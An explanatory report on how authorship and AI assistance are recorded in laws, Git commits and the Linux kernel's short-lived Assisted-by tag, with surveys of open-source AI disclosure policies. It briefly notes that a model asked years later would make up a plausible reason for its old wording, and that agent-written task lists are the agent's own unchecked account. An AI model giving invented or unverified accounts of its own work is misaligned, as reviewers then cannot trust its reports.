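# Recording AI contributions to laws, standards and code

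## What a later reviewer needs to know about a text

AI systems now help write bills, regulations, court orders, technical standards and the shared codebases that much other software runs on. These are *authoritative texts*, meaning that they bind people or that other work depends on them. A *provenance record* is any stored information about how such a text came to be, including who or what produced it, from what inputs, who checked it and who approved it. Institutions kept such records long before AI. Legislatures keep drafting histories, US agencies compile an administrative record behind each decision, and software projects log changes to their code. These practices developed around human writers, and institutions are now working out what to add when an AI system writes part of a text.

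Such records matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose a national water regulator issues a rule with this sentence in it: "An operator must notify the authority within 72 hours of confirming contamination." Three years later a utility finds bacteria in a reservoir and spends eleven days on repeat tests before it regards the finding as confirmed. People fall ill in the meantime, and the utility has complied with the rule. Had the sentence said "detecting", the clock would have started on the first day. A reviewer, perhaps a judge or a public inquiry, opens the file to find out how the word "confirming" got there. If an AI system helped with the draft, the reviewer has five questions:

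1. Which passages did an AI system produce, and which system was it?
2. What did people tell the system, and what material did they give it?
3. What did people change in its output, and what did they reject?
4. Who checked the result, and how?
5. Who approved it, and on what stated grounds?

The fault depends on how "confirming" got into the rule. If the instruction used "detecting" and the system wrote "confirming", the regulator missed a drafting error and should probably check the system's other drafts. If an official had pasted in an industry submission that used the phrase "confirmed" contamination, the system may have copied the industry's word into the rule. If the system wrote "detecting" and a lawyer changed it, the AI did not contribute to the harm. If the minister approved the rule with a note that false alarms cost utilities too much, "confirming" was a policy choice, and the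 reviewer should judge it as one.

In February 2026, the oracle that supplies prices to Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, valued a token called cbETH at $1.12 when the market price was around $2,200. Moonwell liquidated 1,096 cbETH of its users' holdings and was left with about $1.8 million in bad debt. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to one proposed code change, submitted by a named core contributor and co-authored by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The record named both a person and an AI system, but people still disagreed about the cause. The Web3 Is Going Just Great incident log entry *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that a security auditor first attributed the flaw to Claude and later softened the criticism, saying that senior developers could have made the same mistake. Moonwell had also taken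 on almost $3.7 million in bad debt from a different mispriced asset in November 2025, so a reviewer would want to know about its checking at least as much as about its choice of model.

### Producing, answering for and deciding

Ordinary records tend not to distinguish between who wrote a text, who decided what it should say, and who is answerable for it. An author's name usually stands for all three, which does no harm when one person writes and signs a letter. When AI is involved, these roles often belong to different parties.

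An episode from the development of Git, the version-control system that most software projects use, shows the split. On 9 November 2025 ZheNing Hu (2025) sent the project a patch, or proposed code change, that ended with two lines about its origin. One was Hu's sign-off, which certifies that the person named has the right to submit the change. The other credited a co-author, "Aone-Agent", with an email address at Alibaba. When a second version arrived with the same two lines, Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano (2025), asked what this "second author" was, how its presence fitted with the obligation Hu had taken on by signing off, and how Hu had made sure that nothing in the patch was copied.

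Going by those two lines, the agent produced at least part of the patch and Hu is responsible for it. A maintainer, not Hu or the agent, decides whether Git gets the new feature. The credit to the agent doesn't show who thought of the design or which lines of the patch the agent wrote.

Deciding also differs from approving. The approver is the person or body whose act gives a text its force, such as a minister, a judge or a maintainer who merges code. A minister who signs a two-hundred-page regulation approves every word but may have decided only a dozen points. In the water example, quite possibly nobody decided the point. The system may have supplied "confirming" because the phrase is common in reporting rules, and the drafter may have left it in without considering it before the minister signed. A record that lists only names and approvals would look the same if the ministry had argued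 over the word for a month.

### What Git stores

Git deserves a closer look because its records are among the most detailed that any community of writers keeps. Its unit is the commit, one recorded change. If the water regulator kept its drafts in Git, the commit that brought in the fatal word might look like this (the names are invented and the identifiers shortened):

```
tree 9f3c41
parent 27ab08
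author Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org> 1793000000 +0000
committer Tom Berg <tom@example.org> 1793090000 +0000

Start the reporting period at confirmation

Assisted-by: DraftModel 2
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
```

The "tree" line identifies the complete set of files after the change, and "parent" identifies the commit before it. According to Git's documentation of its data model, Git works out the difference from the parent whenever somebody asks to see it, rather than storing it. The long numbers are times in seconds since 1970.

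Author and committer are separate fields because in many projects one person writes a change and another brings it into the official version. The Git handbook chapter *Viewing the Commit History* defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. During the argument over Hu's patch, which concerned this field, Hamano (2025) described the committer as whoever "was at the keyboard" when the commit was created and the author as whoever wrote the change.

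Git takes both names from settings on the user's computer and does not check them. According to the manual for Git's commit command, using a personal name is a convention that the software does not enforce, and the name has no effect on authentication.

The last two lines of the example are trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of the commit message. Projects use them to track whatever they want, such as "Reviewed-by" for a reviewer, "Acked-by" for someone who has no objection and, in some projects, "Assisted-by" for an AI system. A program can easily collect and count trailers, but they are only text. The manual for Git's trailer tool includes a recipe that automatically adds a "Signed-off-by" line, with the configured name, to any message that lacks one. A reviewer who finds a sign-off therefore cannot tell from the line whether Ana Ruiz typed it or a script added it. A trailer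 also applies to the whole commit, so "Assisted-by: DraftModel 2" on a change of four hundred lines does not show which lines the model wrote.

Git is weakest at recording what people changed or rejected. If Ana edits the model's draft before she commits it, Git has no record of the original draft. If she commits the draft first and then amends that commit, Git creates a new commit with the same parent and leaves the old one outside the visible history. A local log tracks the old commit for a while, but Git does not share that log with other copies of the project and may permanently delete the commit once its log entry expires.

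### What a hash and a signature prove

The identifiers in a Git commit are cryptographic hashes, which are short strings that a fixed procedure computes from data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and with a sound procedure nobody can feasibly construct other data that gives the same one. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents, which include its parent's identifier, so altering an old commit changes its identifier and that of every commit descended from it.

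A reviewer who has a hash published at the time, for example in an official gazette, can use it to prove that the text matches the version from that date. Without an independent copy of the hash, the check proves much less, because anyone who controls the only repository can rewrite its history and compute new hashes to match. A matching hash also doesn't show that the contents are true, since a commit with a false author line gets a hash too.

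A digital signature identifies who signed a text. The signer computes it from the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the federal standard for signatures. Its web page *Digital Signatures* says that a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The February 2023 version of NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party, since the signatory cannot easily disown it later.

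If Ana had signed her commit, she would find it hard to deny three years later. The signature would not show that she wrote the sentence, that she read it, or that the trailer names the right model. It ties the text to a key, and the link from the key to Ana depends on who could use it. Git has a setting that signs commits by default, so an AI agent working in her account might well produce commits under her signature while she was away.

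### The W3C PROV model, applied to one sentence

Git's fields suit files and people. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a more general vocabulary that can describe the history of anything, using three kinds of item. An entity is a thing, such as a document or one version of a sentence. An activity happens over time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. Agents may be people, organisations or running software, so PROV-DM can cover AI systems without being changed.

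The table applies PROV to the water regulator's sentence, using a simplified form of the PROV notation. "Draft 1" is the model's version and "draft 2" is the version after Ana's edits.

| PROV statement | What it records |
|---|---|
| used(drafting, instruction) | The drafting session drew on Ana's instruction |
| wasGeneratedBy(draft 1, drafting) | The session produced the first version |
| wasAssociatedWith(drafting, DraftModel 2) | The model had a part in the session |
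| actedOnBehalfOf(DraftModel 2, Ana) | The model worked for Ana |
| actedOnBehalfOf(Ana, regulator) | Ana worked for the regulator |
| wasDerivedFrom(draft 2, draft 1) | Ana's version came out of the model's |
| wasAttributedTo(draft 2, Ana) | Ana bears some responsibility for the edited version |

A reviewer can use these seven statements to trace the published words back to the instruction. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives a similar example, in which a blogger notices an apparent error in a newspaper's crime chart and uses the record to trace the chart to the man who made it and the company he acted for.

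PROV does not express everything a reviewer wants to know. Its delegation statements show who acted for whom, but not how much responsibility each party bears. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and all of them are responsible in some way. PROV also has no fixed roles, so each institution has to define for itself what "checker" or "approver" means.

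Suppose Ana gave the model six documents, including the industry submission. PROV can record that the session used all six. Whether the sentence *derives* from the submission is a separate claim. W3C illustrates the difference with a painter who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. PROV doesn't specify how to establish derivation, and this is hard to do for a language model, so an honest record can often include only that the session used the submission.

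A reviewer also needs to know who made the record. PROV allows for this with bundles, which are named sets of statements that can have their own provenance. A bundle that the drafting software wrote during the session deserves more trust on details than one that Ana put together from memory for the inquiry.

Researchers have begun to extend PROV for AI. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) records an AI agent's prompts, responses and decisions and links them to the wider workflow in which they occur. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of AI in scientific computing, explains that this is needed because a conventional record can show that one task used another's output without showing why the process took that path. The review calls for an explicit record of such decisions, linking the model's state and input to the decision rule, the resulting action and its consequences. The survey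 *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that most of an agent's activity fits PROV's existing terms or stricter versions of them. But PROV does not directly express whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because that requires comparing their contents. For the water rule, PROV could log that Ana consulted a report on bacterial growth, but it would need an extension to record that the report contained an argument against waiting for confirmation.

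### Why AI strains the older records

The older records rest on the assumption, rarely written down, that whoever submits a text composed it or at least understood it. Hamano's definitions of author and committer both refer to a person. But an AI agent may run Git with nobody at the keyboard. The developer Justin Poehnelt points out that the agent uses its owner's identity by default, which makes its commits hard to tell from the owner's. Poehnelt's remedy is to put a bot's name in both the author and committer fields. This makes the agent's commits distinguishable, but they no longer show who owns the bot or who set it to work unless the bot's name or a trailer identifies them.

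The assumption was arguably never quite true. Ministers sign what drafters write, and programmers paste in code they found elsewhere. Sign-off rules such as the Linux kernel's have contributors certify their right to submit a change, not their understanding of it. But in the older cases a human writer had usually picked the word, and an inquiry could call that person as a witness. Thin records were tolerable partly because people could fill in the gaps from memory.

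If Ana Ruiz accepted the model's sentence after a quick read, she never weighed "confirming" against "detecting" and cannot explain the choice. The reviewer could ask DraftModel 2, if its maker still runs it, but unless someone supplies the old session, the model will make up a plausible reason. The best evidence would be the session log, a record of the prompts, outputs and file changes, but committing or signing a text doesn't oblige anyone to keep the log.

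## The Linux kernel's rule for declaring AI help

For most of 2026, the Linux kernel project asked contributors to add one line to the commit message declaring when an AI system had helped, a much smaller record than a session log. In October its senior developers decided to stop asking for it. The kernel is the core of the operating system that runs Android phones and most web servers. Contributors email patches to public mailing lists, where maintainers, each responsible for a part of the code called a subsystem, review them and pass on the ones they accept. Linus Torvalds then merges these into the official version. A release can bring in more than 14,000 commits, so even a small demand on each contributor adds up, and nobody can check every declaration.

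### Choosing a tag

The argument about disclosure began with a patch written by a large language model (LLM). The kernel developer Sasha Levin described the patch in a conference talk in June 2025, to the surprise of the maintainer who had accepted it. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) recounts the episode and the debate that followed. Jonathan Corbet edits LWN, a news site for Linux developers, and maintains the kernel's documentation, so he is a participant in the story he reports.

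Two proposals appeared that summer. Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, wanted contributors to disclose automatically generated code with a "Generated-by" tag in the commit message. The tag would have covered LLMs and older tools such as Coccinelle, a program that finds and rewrites patterns in C code. Levin proposed "Co-developed-by", a trailer the kernel already used for human co-authors. Human co-authors normally sign off as well, but Levin specified that an LLM should not.

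Some developers thought it was too early for any tag because the project hadn't yet decided whether it wanted LLM-written patches. Others doubted that the information belonged in the commit. Konstantin Ryabitsev wanted it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Jakub Kicinski argued that it mattered only during review and that a permanent mention would be free advertising for the tool. Kees Cook was inclined to agree at first but later favored tags, since the project might one day need to find every patch that a particular tool had made. David Hildenbrand and Ryabitsev suggested naming the tag "Assisted-by" instead of "Co-developed-by".

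Nobody settled how much AI help should require disclosure. Levin asked whether code completion, in which an editor suggests the rest of a line, required it. Steve Rostedt proposed that contributors disclose whenever an AI system created an algorithm for them.

The kernel's leading developers discussed AI help at their annual Maintainers Summit in December 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to document this agreement but did not commit to enforcing it.

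Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, first put the rules in the project's top-level introductory file so that coding assistants would find them. Corbet replied that the file was for humans and suggested a separate document. The second version put the rules there and added to the introductory file only an instruction that any LLM reading it consult the separate document before contributing. Corbet wrote that he would apply the patch unless someone objected strongly, and a few weeks later reported that nobody had. Torvalds merged the policy on 10 February 2026, according to the kernel's history log for the file, and it shipped with version 7.0 on 12 April.

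### What a sign-off certifies

The policy left the older rule on sign-offs in place and made clear how it applies to AI. A "Signed-off-by" line refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that the kernel project adopted in 2004, while the company SCO was claiming in court that IBM had put SCO's code into Linux. A person who signs off certifies one of three things:

- They created the change, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence.
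- The change builds on earlier work whose licence allows them to submit it.
- Somebody else who made this certification gave them the change, and they have not modified it.

They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution, including their name, indefinitely.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that AI agents must not add sign-offs because only humans can legally certify the DCO. An AI system has no legal rights in the code to vouch for, and nobody could hold it responsible for a false certificate. The third option can't be used for AI output for the same reason, since it requires the contributor to have received the patch from someone able to certify it. Someone who submits a patch written entirely by a model must therefore claim to have created part of it or to know that it is based on suitably licensed work. Either claim may be hard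 to justify, which is consistent with the summit's view that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome.

Under the policy, the human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. Later reviewers therefore know who is answerable, but the licensing duty may be impossible to carry out fully. Corbet observed in 2025 that people who submit LLM-generated patches are probably no better placed than maintainers to judge the copyright status of the output.

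### The original format

The policy asked contributors to add a trailer in this form:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The agent is the program or framework through which the contributor uses the model. The square brackets mark optional entries for specialised analysis tools, such as Coccinelle. Contributors were to leave out basic tools such as compilers and editors. A complete commit message under this rule might have looked like this (the people, the driver and the model are invented):

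```
net: examplenic: release receive buffer when start-up fails

If the device does not start, examplenic_open() returns without
releasing the receive buffer, and the memory is lost until the
next reboot. Release the buffer before returning.

Fixes: 4be1c0d92a77 ("net: examplenic: add receive path")
Assisted-by: DraftAgent:draftmodel-2 coccinelle
Signed-off-by: Lena Vogt <lena@example.org>
Reviewed-by: Omar Said <omar@example.org>
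Signed-off-by: Paul Reyes <paul@example.org>
```

Vogt submitted the change and certified the DCO, and Said reviewed it. Reyes, the maintainer, accepted it and added a sign-off when passing it on. The "Fixes" line identifies the older commit that contained the mistake.

A patch from March 2026, Wentland (2026), in *[PATCH v2] scripts/checkpatch*, has the trailer "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4.6" above the sign-offs of two developers at the chip maker AMD. It fixed how checkpatch, a script contributors run to catch formatting mistakes before they submit, handled the tag. The script expected an email address where the new tag had a model name. Levin (2026), in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, reported that the script produced both a warning and an error for the tag, even though the rule required it.

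The documents also differed on how firm the rule was. The policy said contributions "should" include the tag. A 2026 addition to the kernel's patch submission guide said contributors needed to acknowledge any advanced coding tool, and that failure to do so "may impede the acceptance of your work".

### How many commits had the tag

The earliest counts are in Corbet's LWN article *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026), which covers version 7.0 and the changes already waiting for 7.1. Corbet gave another figure on the mailing list on 1 July. The most recent figure is from Levin's October proposal to drop the tag, as reported in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

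| Code counted | When | Commits | Tagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Waiting for 7.1 | April 2026 | over 12,000 | 105 | under 0.9% |
| 7.2, first release candidate | July 2026 | roughly 14,000 (implied) | 706 | about 5% |
| 7.3, up to the seventh release candidate | October 2026 | 18,533 | roughly 1,850 (implied) | about 10% |

The share rose more than fortyfold in six months. Part of the rise must come from growing use of AI and part from contributors learning about the tag, but the figures don't show how much came from each. The 7.0 figure is a particularly poor measure of AI use, because Torvalds merged the policy while taking in changes for that version, and many of them had been written before the rule was official.

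All four counts understate how often AI helped. Corbet wrote in April that many contributors were leaving out tags they should have added. In July, someone replying on the mailing list distinguished people who had never heard of the rule from people who knew it and refused to follow it. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, also mentions at least one maintainer who removed contributors' tags before applying their patches. If that maintainer had handled Vogt's patch, the commit would have looked as if she had written it alone, even though she had followed the rule.

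The rule also left out some forms of help. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* reports that the kernel's guidelines exempt trivial uses of tools, and that in August Torvalds attributed the growing number of fixes partly to AI tools that review code. If a model finds a bug and a person writes the fix, AI has affected what goes into the kernel, but a count of AI-written patches would not include that fix.

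The share of tagged commits also does not measure how much code AI wrote, because a contributor could add the same tag whether a model wrote the whole patch or only translated the commit message.

### The dispute of July 2026

On 1 July the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained that the kernel's history was becoming a free advertising platform for AI companies and asked what anyone meant to do with the model names. Brauner would have preferred to abolish disclosure, since few people outside the core contributors bothered with it, but thought the short tag would at least prompt reviewers to look carefully.

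Corbet answered within minutes, recalling two reasons from the earlier discussions. If a court ruled that a model's output infringed copyright, developers could identify the commits that the model might have tainted. And if a model tended to produce a certain kind of security flaw, they could find the code written with its help. He couldn't guess whether either use would prove valuable. He was more worried that so many people ignored the rule, and he thought the project should either get serious about enforcing it or drop it.

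Jeff Layton took up the second option the next day, with a patch to remove the requirement. He argued that compliance was inconsistent, that the tags advertised proprietary products and that nobody had a clear purpose for the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, asked him not to remove it. Kroah-Hartman didn't care which model contributors named, and was happy for them to make up a name, but he wanted to know when an LLM was involved so he could review the patch accordingly. He said the tag was already useful for many patches in his subsystems. Theodore Ts'o objected to requiring model names because some developers work at companies that let them use unreleased models, whose names may be secret.

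Vlastimil Babka raised the hardest objection, that the rule punished contributors for honesty. Adding the tag invites a stricter review, which a contributor can avoid by leaving it out and denying any use of AI if a maintainer asks. Babka said this had probably already happened among the developers who work on memory management, though nobody could prove it, given the nature of the problem. He concluded that contributors would stop disclosing their use of AI, and that maintainers should instead be free to give low priority to anything that looked like careless AI output, tagged or not.

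Laurent Pinchart replied that hiding AI use has risks too. Kernel development depends on trust, and a contributor whom maintainers believe to be deceiving them can expect tougher treatment or outright rejection. Pinchart also doubted that a slightly harder review would deter people who claimed AI made them so much more productive.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different people. A long-time contributor who hopes to keep sending patches has much more reputation to lose than a newcomer who wants a single commit for a CV. Lorenzo Stoakes had seen many contributors submit undisclosed AI work and then strenuously deny it. He found tags useful for dealing with people who act in good faith. With others, he wanted maintainers to be able to reject patches on strong evidence of AI generation, but said that maintainers did not all agree on this. He expected the project would eventually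 have to limit newcomers to a narrow range of changes until they had earned trust.

If established contributors disclose AI help more often than careless ones, the tagged commits will probably contain fewer bugs than AI-assisted commits in general. A study that compared tagged with untagged code would then make AI look safer than it is.

Some participants thought the tag recorded the wrong thing. One suggested adding a comment to say what the LLM had done, with examples ranging from translating the commit message to writing everything for a submitter who had no idea what the code did. Brauner replied that nobody would enforce this across the whole kernel, but that each subsystem could set its own rules. Pinchart also wanted disclosure, but outside the permanent Git history.

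Ryabitsev had meanwhile tried a compact version in another project, a tool for handling kernel patches. One of its commits has the trailer "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which lists the tasks the model did but not its name. Ryabitsev reported that it was easy to teach an agent to write these trailers itself.

By 22 July, enough people agreed on Brauner's wording that Corbet prepared the patch, though he said he was nervous about applying it without a clear consensus and did not see setting such a policy as his role. The project adopted the patch, and by early September the Linux kernel documentation specified "Assisted-by: LLM", followed by any specialised analysis tools. Ryabitsev had not asked for the task list to be part of that change, and the rule did not include it.

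### Tracing a faulty commit

Suppose attackers break into machines through the examplenic driver in 2029. An investigator finds that Vogt's commit released the receive buffer when start-up failed, as described in its message, but a separate clean-up function already released it. Releasing the same memory twice can let an attacker corrupt it. The investigator wants to know whether DraftModel 2 made this mistake elsewhere.

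With the original tag, one search of the Git history finds every commit that names the model. If 60 of the 706 tagged commits in the first release candidate of 7.2 named DraftModel 2, a few people could read them in a week. Under the July wording, the same search returns all 706 without showing which came from DraftModel 2. With no tag at all, the investigator would have about 14,000 commits to check.

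The list of 60 commits would be incomplete, though. If AI had helped with 20% of all commits and contributors had tagged 5%, about three quarters of the model's work, or some 180 commits, would be missing. How much that matters depends on which of Corbet's two reasons applies. For a security flaw, a sample may be enough. Once the investigator has seen the same double release in eight of the 60 commits, developers can write a Coccinelle script that searches the entire kernel for the pattern, whoever wrote the code. A sample helps less with copyright, because infringing code has no common pattern to search for. A project that removed the model's work from the 60 commits would still have it in the other 180. Brauner's patch described the model names as adding little or no useful information. That is not far wrong for copyright, but it seems too harsh for security.

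Ryabitsev's list would instead help an investigator find out what went wrong in this commit. If the tag read "LLM [tests]", Vogt wrote the faulty line herself and the model's tests failed to catch it. If it read "LLM [codegen]", the model wrote the line, and the investigator should ask how Vogt and Said reviewed it. If it read "LLM [design]", the model helped decide which function should release the buffer, and Vogt may never have considered the alternative. None of the other formats records who made the design decisions.

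Like any trailer, the task list covers the whole commit, not particular lines. When the agent fills in the list, it is describing its own work, and Vogt may not have checked the description. The list also doesn't include what she asked for. It omits the model, so it would not help with the search for similar mistakes. A tag could easily have held both the model name and the tasks, but participants in the July debate treated each extra detail as a burden that somebody had to justify.

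### Removal, and what remains

The shortened tag lasted less than three months. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that the 2026 Maintainers Summit, held in Prague on 8 October, decided to remove the requirement. Levin, who had written the original policy, sent the patch. According to Linuxiac, he argued that the tag was largely ineffective because far more people used AI than the 10% of commits suggested. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others deliberately ignored it, he argued, so maintainers could infer nothing from a missing tag. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported its removal.

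Pinchart objected that clear expectations are worth having even if some people ignore them. Torvalds responded by attacking the whole idea of telling developers not to use AI for particular jobs, which he compared to banning compilers. He thought developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. That is a reasonable argument against a ban, but the tag had never stopped anyone from using AI, and a project's maintainers can allow any tool and still want to know years later which one someone used.

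Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, treated the change as done on 15 October, but Linuxiac noted a day later that Torvalds's tree did not yet include it. By early November, the published Linux kernel documentation included the change. It no longer contains the section on attribution or the instruction for AI agents to add the tag when they commit a bug fix. The ban on AI sign-offs and the submitter's four duties remain.

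Slashdot's headline overstates the decision. The October patch did not change a companion document in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which, as Pinchart pointed out in July, asks contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools. Members of the kernel's Technical Advisory Board wrote the guidelines, which were added to the documentation in January 2026. According to the guidelines, knowing which parts of a contribution came from people and which from tools helps the project use its reviewers' limited time well. Maintainers can still demand extra testing for a tool-generated patch or reject it without a detailed review.

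LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes LWN's account of the summit, in which maintainers still wanted to know how a contributor had made a patch but agreed that the permanent changelog need not record it. They suggested putting this information in the cover letter instead, as Ryabitsev had in 2025.

A cover letter has room to describe the division of work more clearly than any version of the trailer could. When Torvalds posted his own AI-assisted patches that same month, he explained in the cover letter that Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation and had reviewed the code under his direction, and that he had run the benchmarks himself.

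Git does not store cover letters. They survive in the mailing lists' public archives, but the investigator has to find the right one. Some commits make this easy. The one that added the companion guidelines includes a link to the mailing-list discussion and the identifier of the original email. If Vogt's commit did the same, the investigator could go straight to her explanation. Otherwise, the investigator would have to search the archive for the subject line and work out which version of the patch the maintainer had accepted.

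LPAR complains that when serious defects are found, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. This is too pessimistic for a single commit with a good cover letter, but much closer to the truth for a search across the whole kernel, because contributors describe their tools in free text, with no fixed label to search for.

LPAR also argues that the kernel could lose the ability to enforce its licence without a record of which code is AI-generated, because US copyright does not protect purely AI-generated material and the US Copyright Office expects applicants to distinguish it from human work. This argument overstates what has changed. The decades of code that people wrote before LLMs are unaffected, and the tag never identified which lines in a commit came from a model.

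## How often AI-written code is declared in open-source projects

The kernel project had a rule and a fixed label, so Corbet and Levin could count the commits that carried the label. Most open-source projects have neither. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pull requests, found no guidelines on AI agents in 86.9% of the repositories it covered. A pull request is a proposed change on the code-hosting site GitHub, equivalent to an emailed patch in kernel development. Researchers have tried to find out how much AI-written code goes undeclared by reading projects' rules, counting contributors' labels and, more ambitiously, judging the code itself.

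### What projects ask for

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*) searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories for rules on AI contributions and found them in 245. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the kernel, and classified all 281 policies by hand. When two of the researchers independently classified the same 30 policies, they agreed on 90% of the labels.

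Of the 281 policies, 137 (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, 13 (4.6%) explicitly don't require it, and 131 give no guidance on disclosure. Some of those 131 are presumably among the 42 policies that ban AI-written code, which leaves nothing to disclose. Of all the projects and organisations surveyed, fewer than 7% were found to have a disclosure requirement, though the search covered only certain files and certain words and may have missed some.

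Policies that specify where to disclose AI use usually name the pull request's description (68 of 105 mentions) rather than the commit message (28). GitHub stores the description but Git does not, so it has the same weakness as the kernel's cover letters. Policies differ more on what to disclose. Hora and colleagues counted 122 requirements: 56 for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the agent's name, 16 for the extent of its use and nine for the model version. These rules would give little help to an investigator looking for one model's mistakes across many projects. Requests for prompts are even rarer, although one project, Plate, asks for prompts or session logs where possible.

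Many policies also leave contributors to judge how much AI help needs declaring. Actual Budget, a personal finance program, asks for a note only if AI generated a "significant" portion. Godot, a game engine, defines "substantial" code in its policy and presumes a change of under 15 lines is trivial. The faulty examplenic fix, which releases one buffer, would probably fall under that limit.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers gave a similar result. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found 118 policies in 1,000 repositories and counted 60 (51%) that required disclosure. That count is slightly generous, since their examples of required disclosure include Electron, whose maintainers only encourage it. They also described PicoClaw, a project developed largely with AI, which makes contributors choose one of three levels:

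- **Fully AI-generated:** AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
- **Mostly AI-generated:** AI produced a draft, and the contributor changed it significantly.
- **Mostly human-written:** the contributor led, and AI provided suggestions or nothing at all.

The first two levels show a reviewer roughly how much a person changed, which the kernel's tag never did. The third is less useful because it groups contributors who took an AI system's suggestions with those who didn't use one. Kornia, a computer vision library, has a separate level for work without AI and promises not to punish contributors over the unclear boundary between "assisted" and "generated". SHAP, a library for explaining machine-learning predictions, has Claude grade its own involvement. The scale distinguishes between code Claude wrote independently, code it wrote at the user's direction, and code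 the user wrote with its advice. This comes closest to recording who decided what, although, like Ryabitsev's task list, it is the agent's own account.

These rules are also new and still changing. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated AI policy files and found that projects had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half. A reviewer who finds an unlabelled commit will first have to work out which rule applied when it was submitted.

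### One commit under five rules

Suppose Lena Vogt's coding agent writes most of a 40-line fix and adds "Co-authored-by: DraftAgent" to the commit message. The table shows what five projects would require her to do with it, according to the policies collected by Hora and colleagues and by Hora and Robbes.

| Project | What Vogt must do | What Git keeps |
|---|---|---|
| FreeCAD, a design program | Describe the technology in the pull request and name it in a trailer | A trailer |
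| RustPython, a version of Python | Replace the line with "Assisted-by", and state the tool and the extent of its help | The agent, the model version and the extent |
| requests, a Python library for web requests | Remove the line and take full ownership of the code | No sign of AI |
| Actual Budget | Add a short note to the pull request | Whatever the agent added |
| ClickHouse, a database | Nothing | Whatever the agent added |

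FreeCAD requires both an explanation in ordinary language for maintainers and a trailer that programs can find later. Nextcloud, a file-sharing system, has a similar rule, which its maintainers say is meant to make each commit fully traceable.

The maintainers of requests allow AI help but forbid the co-author tag. They also require contributors to take responsibility for every line, which suggests that they see a co-author credit as a way of sharing the blame. But a project can name the model and still hold the human fully responsible, as the kernel's old format did. ClickHouse's maintainers don't require disclosure because they regard AI as a normal tool, like an editor or a keyboard. Torvalds similarly compared it to a compiler. The maintainers of Goose, which is itself an AI agent, tell contributors it would be odd if they had not used AI.

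Large infrastructure projects also differ on whether contributors must disclose AI-written code. Debian, a Linux distribution, voted in 2026 to make disclosure optional, while Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, requires it.

Maintainers who want disclosure mostly want it to help them review the code. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how projects govern AI contributions, identifies the main benefit as saving maintainers the work of finding out how a contributor made a change. For example, Spec Kit's maintainers explain that without disclosure they cannot easily tell how much scrutiny to apply. A note in the pull request is enough for that purpose, which may be why few policies ask for a permanent line in the Git history.

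Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular repositories and found instruction files for agents in 26.3% of them. Among repositories whose files had rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibited crediting AI there, about twice the share that required it. Rules on pull request descriptions more often required disclosure (5.8%) than prohibited it (1.9%). These figures are rough, because language models classified the rules, and their classifications matched each other much more closely than they matched the human reviewer's. Even so, the prohibitions make tag counts a poor way to compare projects, since two projects can use AI equally and leave very different records if one tells its agents not to credit AI in commit messages.

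### Tags that tools add by themselves

"Co-authored-by" began as a way to credit people. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes it as a GitHub feature in which a developer adds the trailer to a commit message and GitHub displays the named co-author beside the main author. Some coding agents now add the trailer by default, so its presence or absence may reflect only which tool the contributor used and whether they changed its settings.

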